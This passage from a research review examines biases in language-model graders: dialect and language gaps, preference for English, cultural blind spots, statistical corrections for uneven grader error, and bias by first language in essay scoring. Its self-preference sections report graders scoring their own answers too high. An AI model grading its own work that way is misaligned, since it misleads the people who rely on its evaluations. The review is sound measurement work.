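General-purpose language models prompted for ratings showed a more consistent bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three such models to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, including intelligence and politeness. The same tweets make up most of Mire and colleagues' human-written pairs. All three models generally gave the mainstream versions higher scores on positive traits and lower scores on negative ones. When the models rated each tweet alone, the gap in ratings of how articulate the tweets were had effect sizes of 0.59 to 0.69.

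The gaps generally grew when a model was given both versions side by side. For DeepSeek-V3, one of the three models, the average effect size rose by 52%. A grader checking whether an answer is correct might behave differently from one rating the tone of a tweet. Still, these results mean that the mixed findings for reward models on human-written dialect do not apply to every kind of grader, and that pairwise grading may be more prone to this bias than scoring one text at a time.

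### Accuracy across languages

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, measured both failures in 15 languages. They used 11,478 multiple-choice exam questions that professional translators had translated into 14 languages besides English. Each grader received a question with the correct option and one wrong option, and had to pick the better one. The reference labels came from the exam's answer key, and the prompt instructed graders to ignore the language of the answers. The seven graders were GPT-5.1, Llama 3.3 70B, two sizes of Qwen3, the multilingual model Aya Expanse, and two models built for grading, Prometheus 2 and M-Prometheus.

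When both answers were in the same language, the graders did best in European languages, less well in Asian ones and worst in Swahili and Yoruba. They did better in Italian than in Japanese or Chinese, even though there is more training text in Japanese and Chinese, so the amount of text cannot fully explain the gaps. Similarity to English may also matter. The gaps between languages were smallest in mathematics and engineering and largest in subjects such as psychology, business and economics.

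These accuracy figures measure knowledge as well as grading skill. A grader that cannot recall a fact about psychology when the question is in Yoruba will pick the wrong option even if it reads both options correctly.

In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) used material closer to what graders usually see. The LLMBar benchmark contains 419 instructions, each with two answers, one of which objectively follows the instruction better. GPT-4.1 Mini was told to translate every item into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English, preserving any mistakes in the answers. Four graders then judged all three versions. The accuracy figures below count a tie as half right.

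| Grader | English | Chinese | Mixed | Verdicts that changed between English and Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 73.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 74.4% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 82.9% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 88.9% | 11.1% |

Between 10.7% and 14.4% of verdicts changed when Yin switched from English to Chinese or to the mixture. Even within English, swapping the order of two answers changed Claude's verdict on 13.6% of items and DeepSeek's on 9.3%, almost as often as switching to Chinese did. The fall in accuracy is better evidence of a language gap, because random changes in both directions would partly cancel out. Translation mistakes could explain some of the fall. When Yin removed 19 items that an automatic check had flagged as risky, 9.1% to 13.8% of verdicts still changed.

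In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) found a larger gap for Swahili. KC took ten good answers each in English, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili and made worse versions, for example by cutting off the end, changing numbers or repeating sentences. The original answer is better by design, so the test needs no human labels. The only grader was a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, small enough to run on a laptop.

| | English | Hindi | Arabic | Swahili |
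|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the undamaged answer | 81.5% | 83.5% | 77.0% | 66.0% |
| Same verdict after swapping the order | 63% | 67% | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the padded answer | 7.5% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Combined reliability score | 0.700 | 0.714 | 0.695 | 0.550 |

The combined score rewards accuracy and consistency and penalises a grader for favouring one position or longer answers. The Swahili score is 16.4 points (23%) lower than the Hindi score, though KC describes the gap as 23 points.

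Each language has only ten original answers, so small differences mean little. The padding result for Hindi comes from 10 wrong choices out of 40, compared with 3 out of 40 in English. Some kinds of damage may also work differently across scripts. One method removes capitalised words, but Hindi and Arabic have no capital letters. This problem does not affect the gap between English and Swahili, which both use the Latin alphabet.

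### Agreement with native speakers

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared graders with people. For each of six African languages, three native speakers labelled up to 250 chatbot responses to harmful requests as complying, refusing or missing the point of the request. The researchers used the majority label as the reference and left out responses on which all three speakers disagreed.

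| Language | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 79.8% | 75.3% | 72.0% |
| Hausa | 69.5% | 75.7% | 73.6% |
| Chichewa | 66.1% | 71.2% | 67.6% |
| Yoruba | 60.6% | 67.3% | 69.0% |
| Igbo | 57.8% | 64.7% | 67.1% |
| Amharic | 57.0% | 62.6% | 60.1% |

With GPT-4.1 as the grader, agreement was about 80% in Swahili but around 60% or lower in Yoruba, Igbo and Amharic. (The Yoruba figure is below 60% in the paper's text but 60.6% in its table.) The two newer graders did better in those three languages and worse in Swahili. The gap between the best and worst language shrank from about 23 percentage points to about 13.

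Amharic has more resources than some of the other languages but had the lowest agreement with all three graders. Akinode and colleagues suggest that its script, Ge'ez, makes the language harder for graders. Differences in the responses may also explain some of the variation between languages. A plain refusal is easier to classify than a confused reply, so agreement would be higher in a language with more refusals even if the grader read every language equally well.

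### Preference for English

Zhou and colleagues measured graders' language preference by pairing an English answer with one in another language. They took each grader's accuracy when the correct answer was in English and subtracted its accuracy when the correct answer was in the other language. A positive difference means the grader favours English.

Most graders favoured English answers when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus almost always favoured the other language. M-Prometheus may therefore be rewarding answers written in the same language as the question. That is reasonable when grading a chatbot, but not in this test, because the prompt told it to ignore language.

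Yin found no general preference for English when the four graders compared the better answer from each pair with its Chinese translation. They declared a tie in 82% to 98% of comparisons, and otherwise all four picked Chinese more often than English. Claude Haiku had the clearest preference, choosing Chinese in 15.0% of comparisons and English in 2.6%.

The two studies are compatible. Zhou and colleagues allowed no ties, so a grader that was unsure which answer was right still had to choose, and the language of the answers could determine its choice. Yin's graders did not have to choose. Chinese is also one of the languages that models handle best, so Yin's result is weak evidence of how the same graders would treat Yoruba.

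Studies of graders that score one answer at a time also seem to conflict. Zhou and colleagues cite several that found lower scores for text in languages with little training data. But *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of multilingual and low-resource grading, cites a study in which GPT-4 tended to give higher scores when human raters disagreed. This tendency was strongest in lower-resource languages and those not written in the Latin alphabet.

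One possible explanation is that graders give middling scores to text they process poorly. *JuICE* (2026) reports that an earlier benchmark observed this pattern in lower-resource languages. Suppose a grader gives 3 out of 5 to everything in Yoruba. That score is too low for an expert translation that deserves a 5 and too high for a garbled chatbot reply that deserves a 1. The grader's signed error would then depend on the quality of the answers researchers tested.

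### Does predictable text explain the preference?

Earlier research found that graders tend to favour text with low perplexity. A model often predicts text less well in languages that made up little of its training data, so an apparent preference for English could be a preference for predictable text. Zhou and colleagues tested this by calculating each answer's perplexity under the grader. They first had GPT-4.1 rewrite the answers in the grader's style so that unfamiliar phrasing would not distort the result, and then included only the words that carried the answer in the calculation.

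Graders tended to favour the more predictable answer, but only weakly. The correlation between preference and the difference in perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. M-Prometheus also favoured an English answer more when the alternative was in Chinese than when both answers were in English, even where the difference in perplexity was the same.

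The researchers then fitted two regressions. The first predicted the grader's preference from perplexity alone, and the second added a term for each pair of languages:

preference = *a* + *b* × (difference in log perplexity) + (term for the language pair)

Perplexity does not fully explain M-Prometheus's preference, because adding language terms improved the predictions. The improvement was largest for low-resource languages such as Yoruba and much smaller for Chinese.

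Perplexity is therefore only part of the explanation, though its share is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues point out that errors in their perplexity estimates would make perplexity look less important than it is. Perplexity is also an average per token, and language models usually split Yoruba words into more tokens than English ones, so perplexities may not be comparable between the two languages. The language terms could partly be correcting for that.

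*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a different bias, graders' preference for their own answers. It measures this bias with a ratio that is above 1 when a grader favours its own answers. Among the quarter of texts most predictable to each grader, the ratio was still 1.48 on coding problems. It was only 1.03 on health conversations, so predictability may explain most of the bias there.

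The dialect results do not fit a simple preference for predictable text either. In *The Dialect Tax*, reasoning problems were harder for all nine language models to predict in African American English than in mainstream English, with perplexity about 75% higher on average. If this is also true of tweets, reward models that simply favoured predictable text would all have scored the mainstream tweets higher, but only six of the 17 that Mire and colleagues tested clearly did.

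### Errors about particular cultures

A grader can read a language well and still miss mistakes about the people who speak it. *JuICE* tests for such mistakes with 1,050 stories, ideas and pieces of advice that language models wrote about life in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. The responses are in English and in each country's main language. In one story set in Bangladesh, for example, a character visits a coffee shop, though local readers would expect a roadside tea stall.

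Native speakers and two language models marked cultural and linguistic errors in the responses, and the researchers kept an error only if every human who checked it agreed. This left 7,470 errors for the graders to find. The best grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of them, and 46% of the passages it flagged matched a confirmed error. Its F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.51. Some of its other flags may have been reasonable, since the researchers dropped errors that people disagreed about.

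The two language models that helped mark the errors are closely related to some of the graders, which may have given those graders an advantage. No grader caught more than 48% of the errors that people had found on their own.

Graders were best at catching wrong facts and obvious language mistakes, and worst at noticing when a response left out cultural context that readers needed. The six strongest graders caught only 19% to 31% of these omissions. Giving one open model, Gemma 4 31B, definitions and examples of each type of error raised the share of errors it found from 34% to 39%, but also raised the share of its flags that were wrong.

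The researchers warn against treating each country's results as a measure of how well graders understand its culture. In Bengali responses, most of the errors that people found were obvious language mistakes or wrong facts, while in American responses most were subtler. A grader could therefore score higher for Bangladesh just because the errors were easier to spot.

### How often researchers check

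The review of multilingual grading, which covers 33 papers on multilingual or low-resource settings, found that researchers often don't check their graders where checks are most needed. In 23 of the papers, researchers compared the grader with human or other reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. One team built a grader for conversations in five languages but tested it against human ratings only in English.

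Eight of the 33 papers reported neither checking the grader against reference labels nor testing its consistency, and three of these graded text in low-resource languages. Ten of the 33 used only GPT models as graders, so a weakness in those models could affect many studies.

The review also cites a test of how consistent graders are across 25 languages. The average Fleiss' kappa was about 0.3, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved it. A developer therefore cannot assume that a grader validated in English will work in other languages. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends validating both the grader and its prompting strategy in each language. Correcting the scores later would also require the grader's error rates in each language.

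### How far the parallel with detectors holds

Detectors tend to flag predictable text as machine-written, while graders tend to favour it. A conventional style could therefore raise a writer's risk of being falsely flagged and raise the grade of a chatbot's answer. If only predictability mattered, detectors would flag African American English less often than mainstream English, and graders would give it lower scores. Neither tool follows this pattern consistently. The Desklib detector in *BAID* flagged messages in African American English more often than mainstream ones, and nine reward models favoured tweets in the dialect.

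Graders' accuracy gaps between languages have a more consistent direction than gaps in detectors' false-positive rates. Studies by KC and by Zhou and colleagues both compared English with Swahili and found graders less accurate in Swahili. Graders' preferences are more like detector errors, whose direction usually depends on the tool. One grader may favour English while another favours the language of the question.

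Detectors and graders also allow different kinds of test. If researchers use a language model to rewrite a student's essay in another dialect, a detector that flags the essay is no longer clearly wrong, because a model helped write it. Graders judge quality rather than authorship, so researchers can translate a chatbot's answer and compare a grader's scores for the same content in two languages. However, the translation may also change the quality of the answer.

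Exam keys and deliberately damaged answers give graders a definite right answer, but most grading involves longer responses whose quality is debatable. Akinode and colleagues used real chatbot responses, so their test is closer to everyday grading. But a grader that disagrees with the majority of three native speakers is not always wrong.

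## How do uneven grader errors distort comparisons between models, prompts and topics?

A grader's errors distort a comparison only when they differ between the two things being compared. If a grader adds five points to every model's score, the gaps between models stay the same. But if it lowers one model's score by 0.5 points and another's by 7.5, two equally good models will appear seven points apart. A single accuracy figure for the whole test can't show that the errors differ between models.

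### The error in a reported difference

Suppose a grader marks answers correct or incorrect, and θ is the share of a group's answers that are truly correct. The grader's reported score includes the correct answers it accepts and the incorrect ones it accepts by mistake:

reported score = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Subtracting θ gives the signed error, *b*, which is the share of answers wrongly accepted minus the share wrongly rejected:

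*b* = (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity) − θ × (1 − sensitivity)

Each group's reported score is its true score plus its signed error. For groups A and B, then:

reported difference = true difference + (*b* of A − *b* of B)

Epidemiologists have long used this identity for medical tests that work better in some groups than in others. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) applies it to studies of language models.

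In the example below, both groups of answers are equally good, but the grader rejects more of group B's correct answers.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 70% | 70% |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 85% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Reported score | 69.5% | 62.5% |
| Signed error | −0.5 points | −7.5 points |
| Agreement with reference labels | 93.5% | 86.5% |

If group B supplies 10% of the answers, the grader agrees with the reference labels 92.8% of the time overall. The grader's errors cause the whole seven-point gap between the groups, even though most readers would consider that level of agreement good validation. The groups could be two models, two prompts, two topics or two languages.

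When sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups, the reported difference equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). This multiplier, Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often. Equal error rates therefore shrink a true difference but cannot reverse it unless the grader is worse than chance, whereas unequal error rates can reverse it even when the grader is better than chance.

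### A prompt effect that mostly disappeared

Crayton had six language models answer 180 questions about nonexistent cities, films and scientists, and varied how much the prompts pressed them for an answer. An automatic scorer checked whether each response made an unsupported claim about the invented subject. It used fixed rules and sent ambiguous responses to a language model.

On a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer had an F1 of 0.916 against labels from another language model, Mistral Large 3. Across prompt conditions, its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% and its signed error from −4.2 to +14.6 points. F1 does not count true negatives, so it can stay high even when false positives are common in one condition.

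Crayton then compared four follow-up prompts on the same 300 question-model pairs. A neutral prompt asked the model to reconsider. A "certainty" prompt expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. A "confidence" prompt added that the subject existed and asked for an answer without hedging. A fourth told the model to assume that the subject existed and answer directly. The table gives the percentage-point differences in how often the models made unsupported claims.

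| Comparison | Automatic scorer | Mistral Large 3 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty minus neutral | +9.3 | +2.3 | +2.3 |
| Confidence minus neutral | +11.3 | +7.0 | +10.7 |
| Confidence minus "assume it exists" | −16.3 | −16.7 | −19.0 |

The effect of the certainty prompt fell from 9.3 points to 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.2 to +7.8, so there may be no effect. The other two effects kept their direction. The second row illustrates the identity. The scorer flagged unsupported claims in 39.7% of neutral responses and 51.0% of confidence responses, while Mistral flagged them in 40.0% and 47.0%. The scorer's signed errors were therefore −0.3 and +4.0 points, and it overstated the difference between the prompts by the gap between those errors, 4.3 points.

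Language models, not people, assigned the reference labels. The two models disagreed on only 4.75% of the 1,200 responses, but they could share mistakes, and changing seven labels would erase the remaining 2.3 points. The evidence that false-positive rates differ between conditions is also weak. The 33.3% rate is 7 of 21 responses, and a statistical test did not reject equal rates across all six conditions (p = 0.105). The certainty prompt result does not depend on that test. On identical cases, the scorer overstated the prompt's effect by 7.0 points relative to Mistral (interval 1.3 to 12.8).

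### Correcting scores with sensitivity and specificity

If a researcher knows the grader's error rates, solving the first formula for θ recovers the true score:

θ = (reported score + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for graders. In the example, group A's corrected score is 0.595 ÷ 0.85, and group B's is 0.525 ÷ 0.75. Both equal 70%, so the false gap disappears.

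Correcting the scores with pooled error rates widens the false gap from 7 points to about 8.3, because the correction divides the gap by the pooled *J* of 0.84. With the grader's overall sensitivity of 94%, the corrected scores are 70.8% for group A and 62.5% for group B. A study that follows the standard advice to correct its scores could therefore make its comparison more misleading.

Correcting each group separately requires human labels from each group, and a small sample leaves the corrected score uncertain. With 100 labelled answers from group B, the margin of error under Lee and colleagues' variance formula is about 9 points either way, even if the grader has scored an unlimited number of other answers. That is wider than the gap the correction is meant to remove. With 1,000 labels, the margin is about 3 points.

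Researchers can reduce uncertainty without adding labels by choosing which answers to label. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten correct and ten incorrect answers, estimating the grader's error rate on each kind, and then labelling more of whichever kind adds more uncertainty.

Crayton tried correcting each prompt separately, using error rates from 48 responses per prompt. This reduced the difference between the confidence and neutral prompts from 11.3 points to 3.2, but the interval around the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7. Having a rater label the same cases under both prompts was far more informative.

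### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a small set of human labels with a large set of grader labels without estimating sensitivity or specificity. For the answers in group B, it could work like this:

1. People label a random sample of 200 answers and accept 142, or 71%.
2. The grader marks the same 200 answers and accepts 128, or 64%.
3. The grader marks 5,000 more answers from the same group and accepts 62.5%.
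4. The researcher uses the grader's results to adjust the human score.

The adjustment in the last step is:

estimate = human score on sample + λ × (grader score on large set − grader score on sample)

With λ set to 1, the estimate is 69.5%, which is the grader's 62.5% plus the 7 points by which it was too harsh on the sample. With λ set to 0, the estimate is just the human score of 71%. A version called PPI++ sets λ to the value that makes the estimate most precise, here about 0.67, which gives an estimate of 70.0%. If the grader is barely better than chance, λ falls close to zero and the estimate relies on the human labels.

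The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on the labelled answers as on the rest, but allows the share of correct answers to differ. Prediction-powered inference generally requires the labelled sample to have the same mix of answers as the full set. If people had labelled easier questions, on which 90% of group B's answers were correct, the grader's signed error on that sample would be −12.5 points instead of −7.5. With λ at 1, prediction-powered inference would then add too much and estimate 75%. Lee and colleagues give this kind of mismatch as a reason to prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction.

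### Reusing one model's error rates for another

A developer that has paid for human labels on one model's answers may want to use the grader error rates estimated from those labels to correct a new model's score. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this shared calibration in simulations where one model was truly 5 points better than the other.

In one set of simulations, the grader's *J* was 0.3 for one model and rose gradually for the other. When the second model's *J* reached 0.6, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw scores, and its 95% intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++, which used labels from each model, stayed comparatively accurate throughout, but the simulations favored it by meeting all its assumptions.

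Shared calibration fails because the correction divides by *J*. This also divides any difference between the two models' signed errors that comes from different error rates. When *J* is 0.3, a 3-point mismatch becomes a 10-point error.

Fiedler also compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions with known answers. Mistral Large was the grader. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The shared correction used error rates from Qwen's answers.

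| Method | Biology (true lead +4.8) | Mathematics (true lead +0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Shared correction | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Separate corrections | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the raw score was 6.7 points too low for Gemma and 10.8 too high for Qwen, which put Qwen well ahead even though Gemma was the better model. The shared correction more than doubled this false lead. PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma first but overstated its lead by 10 points. In mathematics, the grader's *J* was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, a difference that could have been due to chance. The shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead, although the two models were practically tied.

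The biology result may overstate how badly graders usually do. The graders saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and had to decide whether it led to the correct answer. The reference label was whether the final answer was right, so rejecting poor reasoning counted as a grader error if the final answer was correct. Mistral Large and a second grader, Gemma 4 31B, both accepted 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct biology answers, which suggests that those answers were part of the problem.

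### When a grader marks its own answers

Comparisons between models are especially prone to distortion when one of the models is also the grader. Self-preference is a difference in signed error, measured as the grader's leniency toward its own answers minus its leniency toward other models' answers. General leniency is a separate problem that does not affect rankings.

*ProfBench* (2025) measures graders' signed error against human experts' labels. Experts in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting wrote criteria for long reports and marked whether reports by three models met them. The table shows how far several graders' pass rates were above or below the experts', in percentage points.

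| Grader | o3's reports | DeepSeek R1's reports | Grok 4's reports | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +5.5 | +4.6 | +5.0 | 0.9 |
| o3, low effort | +3.8 | +1.5 | +2.6 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −6.5 | −5.2 | −10.2 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | −14.5 | −2.1 | −0.7 | 13.8 |

GPT-4.1 was about 5 points too lenient with every model, so it barely distorted comparisons between them. GPT-4.1 nano was almost unbiased on Grok 4's reports but penalised o3's heavily, even though OpenAI made both the grader and o3. As a grader, o3 favoured its own reports by 1 to 2 points. A shared developer is therefore a reason to check for bias, but it doesn't determine its size or direction.

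A very accurate grader can still treat its own answers differently. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* had models judge whether code passed tests, and a computer could verify the results. GPT-5 was the most accurate of the 12 graders, at 97%, but it was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed for its own code as for code by unrelated models. This may not be favouritism, since a model that misinterpreted a problem when writing the code may do so again when checking it. Either way, GPT-5's score for its own code would be too high relative to other models' scores.

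On HealthBench, the set of health conversations, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points too high. The effect was larger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for criteria about accuracy. These figures are less certain than those for code because the reference was a majority vote of five language models. Not every grader favoured itself. Llama 4 Maverick wrongly passed its own answers less often than those of unrelated models.

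In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other seven did, by 1.22 places on average. General leniency cannot explain this result, because each model had to rank every answer. But no physicians ranked the answers, so the study can't show which rankings were more accurate.

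This happened even though the graders in the main test were not told which model had written which answer. Revealing the names reduced self-preference slightly, by 0.09 places. An answer's style may reveal which model wrote it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models judge sets of story constraints that models had chosen from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when the graders were not told which model had chosen each set. Labels alone brought it back. Graders gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to sets labelled as another model's, whether or not the labels were true.

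*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), a study of political neutrality, checked for this problem before choosing its grader. The study asked 11 models to argue for and against positions on 14 topics, and a grader judged whether each model had helped both sides equally. Three of the models were also candidates for the grader. The study compared each candidate's verdicts on its own work with the average of the other two candidates' verdicts.

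| Candidate grader | Extra "even-handed" verdicts for its own work | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Command-A | +12.9 points | +9.9 to +16.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.2 points | −2.0 to +2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.5 points | −1.4 to 0.0 |

The researchers rejected Command-A and chose Gemini. However, the audit did not subtract each grader's general leniency, so some of the 12.9 points could reflect how leniently Command-A judged all models. Leniency varied a lot between graders. Across all the models, Gemini called 85.9% of the pairs even-handed, while GPT-5.4 mini called 97.2% even-handed. Gemini's own score also had little room for inflation, since nearly all its work was rated even-handed anyway.

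The overall level of neutrality measured in that study therefore depends on the grader, but the same topics showed the most uneven treatment under all three graders. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, similarly adds a model's rank under a second grader when the first grader comes from the same developer as the model.

### Gaps between topics

A grader can make a model that is equally good at two subjects look strong in one and weak in the other. Fiedler measured Gemma 4 31B's error rates on Qwen's answers in four subjects. The last column below applies those rates to a model that is truly correct 70% of the time in every subject.

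| Subject | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported score if 70% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 91.9% | 75.2% | 72% |
| Biology | 97.5% | 55.3% | 82% |
| Law | 85.0% | 63.7% | 70% |
| Engineering | 51.2% | 91.5% | 38% |

The law score is right only because the two kinds of error cancel out. The grader would misjudge about 21% of the answers. Some of the misjudged answers could be correct ones with poor reasoning, which may be why so many engineering answers failed.

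Graders' agreement with people also varies within and between fields. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found agreement with experts of 66% to 96% across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which tests whether AI assistants understand why a request is unsafe, GPT-4.1's agreement with people ranged from 80.0% to 96.4%, depending on which part of that understanding it graded. *ProfBench* reports F1 scores for GPT-5 of 90.2 in physics, 80.9 in consulting, 69.4 in finance and 68.2 in chemistry.

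These figures don't show whether a grader is too harsh or too lenient. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, reports that its grader agreed with people on 88.3% of answers. The grader rejected another 10.8% that people accepted, and accepted only 0.9% that people rejected. It therefore gave the model a score of 62.1%, while people gave it 72.0%. If the grader's errors balanced out in another subject, comparing the two scores would make the model look about 10 points worse at law than it was.

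Percentage agreement can also look high when most answers deserve the same label. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of AI counsellors, a grader agreed with human annotators on 77.9% to 86.8% of conversations, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was only 0.33 to 0.39. Even within a single field, a grader's agreement with experts can vary widely by criterion. *AppellateGen* (2026) compared a grader with four legal experts on 50 appeal cases and found correlations from 0.45 for factual consistency to 0.77 for verdict consistency.

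Physicians also agree with each other more on some topics than on others, with F1 on HealthBench ranging from 0.57 to 0.73 by theme, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026). GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 overall, and *MeditronFO* reports 0.698 for Gemma 4 31B compared with 0.672 for physicians. The choice of reference label can matter more than the topic. In one study in the healthcare review, a grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

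Evidence about safety topics is harder to interpret because some studies have no human labels. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six graders the same responses in English and five other languages. They conclude that graders are less reliable on advice in fields such as finance than on violence. Graders' safety verdicts on advice were less consistent across languages by a measure that corrects for chance, but that measure can be low even when verdicts almost always match. Command-A gave matching verdicts on advice 98.7% of the time but scored only 0.09 because it called nearly everything safe. Disagreement between graders is a clearer problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged most of the advice unsafe, while the others mostly judged it safe, so a model's safety score on this topic would depend heavily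 on the grader.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared graders with human labels on nine sets of texts. Three low-cost language models matched 76% to 79% of the labels on chemistry answers and 70% to 80% on chatbot health replies, but only 14% to 30% on essays by English learners. Exact matches were harder on the essays because they were rated on a scale with several levels rather than yes or no. Even so, individual human raters matched the rounded average of the others 51% of the time. On six of the seven sets that used rating scales, all three models gave lower ratings than people on average. This gap varied between sets, so comparing scores across them would partly measure differences in how harshly the models grade.

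Using several graders reduces some of these gaps more than others. In the study of rubric-based grading, a majority vote of five models reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Votes help less when graders make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the most confident errors that Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of written verdicts, made on the seven sets with rating scales. The three language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Combining the graders' ratings was never clearly better than using the best single grader.

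## Do language models grade essays differently by the writer's background?

Language models can grade essays differently depending on the writer's background. In the largest test, a language model scored German speakers' essays higher than Japanese speakers' essays that human examiners had put in the same band, though some of the gap may be because the German speakers wrote better. Changing an essay's style can lower its score by one or two points out of ten, while telling the grader who the student is has usually had smaller effects.

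Researchers can use student essays, unlike chatbot answers, to compare a grader's errors across groups of writers. Each essay has a human author whose first language, race or age may be on record, and trained examiners have often scored it.

The results may not apply to graders of model outputs. Essay exams reward good English, so a grader has to weigh grammar and vocabulary. Chatbot answers are nearly always fluent, and graders mostly judge whether they are correct or helpful. Rao and Callison-Burch found that graders can also match human labels much less often on essays than on chatbot answers.

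### Eleven first languages

Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, used 12,100 TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007, with 1,100 by speakers of each of 11 first languages. The grader was Gemma 3 27B, an open model trained further on 480 other TOEFL essays and their human scores. It received the official scoring guide, the question and the essay, and returned a score from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. The public data give only a low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5) band for each essay, so Gayed sorted the grader's scores into the same bands.

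The grader agreed with the examiners on 77.8% of the essays and was off by two bands on only two of them. Agreement was nearly equal across languages, from 75.6% for Italian speakers to 79.8% for Turkish speakers, so an audit of agreement alone would have shown almost no gap.

The table also shows agreement for each band. The offset is how far the grader's average score for a group falls above or below its average for all essays in the same band, in standard deviations.

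| First language | Share rated high by examiners | Agreement, all essays | Agreement, medium band | Agreement, high band | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61.2% | 76.5% | 63.6% | 85.6% | +0.55 |
| French | 41.8% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 79.3% | +0.32 |
| Hindi | 58.4% | 78.4% | 79.3% | 79.8% | +0.29 |
| Spanish | 41.6% | 77.5% | 84.2% | 75.1% | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 35.8% | 79.8% | 86.7% | 74.4% | −0.01 |
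| Italian | 28.5% | 75.6% | 83.9% | 70.6% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 31.5% | 79.1% | 89.2% | 68.6% | −0.10 |
| Chinese | 25.0% | 78.5% | 89.4% | 57.5% | −0.23 |
| Arabic | 18.1% | 76.1% | 89.8% | 59.3% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 17.1% | 79.1% | 91.9% | 51.6% | −0.34 |
| Korean | 23.0% | 79.2% | 88.5% | 57.7% | −0.34 |

In the medium band, agreement was lowest for German speakers and highest for Japanese speakers, and in the high band the order reversed. Both results come from the offset in the grader's scores. Higher scores pushed many medium German essays into the high band but left high ones where the examiners had put them. Japanese essays received lower scores, which moved many high essays down to the medium band and kept medium ones in place. Overall agreement looks similar because most German essays were in the high band and most Japanese essays were in the medium band, where the offsets helped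 the grader match the examiners.

If a university used the grader and required a high score, 48% of the Japanese speakers whom examiners had rated high would miss the cutoff, compared with 14% of the German speakers. The grader also raised 52% of the low-band essays by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish, and 34% of those by speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

Gayed describes this as a difference between European and East Asian languages, with a gap of 0.21 to 0.33 points in each band. But region is only a rough guide, because Hindi speakers had a larger positive offset than Spanish or Italian speakers, and Arabic speakers had about the same offset as Chinese speakers.

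### Better essays or a biased grader?

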